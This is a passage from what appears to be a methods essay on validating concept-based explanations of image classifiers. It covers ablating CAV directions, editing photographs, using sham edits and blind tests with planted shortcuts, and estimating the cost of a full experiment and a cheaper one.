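Suppose ablating "stripes" lowers the zebra score by 4.0, against 0.5 for unrelated concepts, but painting over the stripes lowers it by only 0.1 more than the sham edit does. The photographs' positions along the CAV help explain the difference. If the originals average 6.0, the edited ones average 5.7, and people confirm that the stripes are gone, then the vector mostly represents something else, such as close-ups. The network may well use that feature, but the explanation mislabels it as "stripes".

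If the edited photographs average 1.0 instead, the vector does respond to stripes, and the ablation result becomes more doubtful because the ablation may have produced activations that no photograph would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that replacing activations in a chosen subspace can switch on other pathways, creating the illusion that the network normally uses that subspace. The editor may also have strengthened another cue, for instance by drawing a clearer mane. The experimenters need to test both possibilities before claiming that the network relies on stripes.

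If instead the edit has a large effect and ablation has none, the network probably depends on stripes in the picture, but by a route that this ablation missed. This assumes that the editor changed nothing else. The experimenters can repeat the ablation at other layers, but they should report those results as exploratory, because they will have chosen the layers after seeing the first result.

If neither test finds an effect, a substitute such as the mane may be masking it, so the experimenters should also remove the concept and the substitute together. Such tests reduce the number of explanations that fit the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit, rather than choosing one.

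The language model's list and the generator's may also have equally large effects, which can happen if the network relies on exactly what people would expect. The concepts are then probably right, but the results on the natural classifier give no evidence that the generator found them by examining the network. The blind test is more informative in this case. If the generator passes the blind test but loses to the other lists on natural photographs, it can probably detect one strong cue but not the mixture of weaker cues that an ordinary classifier uses.

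Passing this experiment means only that it detected no inconsistency under the edits tried, as Ding and colleagues say of their own test. The result applies only to the chosen network, layer and kind of photograph.

### What is new, and a cheaper version

Researchers already use most parts of this experiment. Held-out data and corrections for multiple tests are standard in statistics, and planted shortcuts, ablation and edited photographs are well established in research on explanations. Sham edits and randomised networks also have precedents, though concept studies use them less consistently. The proposal is to test a generator against all three lists on the same edited photographs, check those photographs against the CAV, and also require a blind test. A pilot study should check the choice of ten classes and a 0.5 margin.

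The full version needs about 16,000 edited images: ten classes, four lists, five concepts, 40 photographs and two versions of each. At the average price per image that Astolfi and colleagues paid, the images would cost roughly $230. Running the searches, training the classifiers and checking the edits would probably cost much more.

With a small budget, an experimenter could test one class and compare only the generator's five concepts with the language model's five. This takes 800 edited images, or about $12 at the same price per image. The experimenter should keep the sham edits and held-out photographs, because without them a good result could come from damage caused by editing or from luck. They can also keep the ablation, since it needs no new images.

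The smaller version should also keep one pair of classifiers, one of which has a planted shortcut. An analyst who guessed which one has it would be right half the time, but an analyst who also names a small yellow star in the corner is unlikely to have guessed. If the generator returns the same concepts for both classifiers, the experimenter has found a serious fault by training only two networks. If it passes, the result covers one class and one planted cue, and the next controls to add are the randomised networks and low-scoring concepts.
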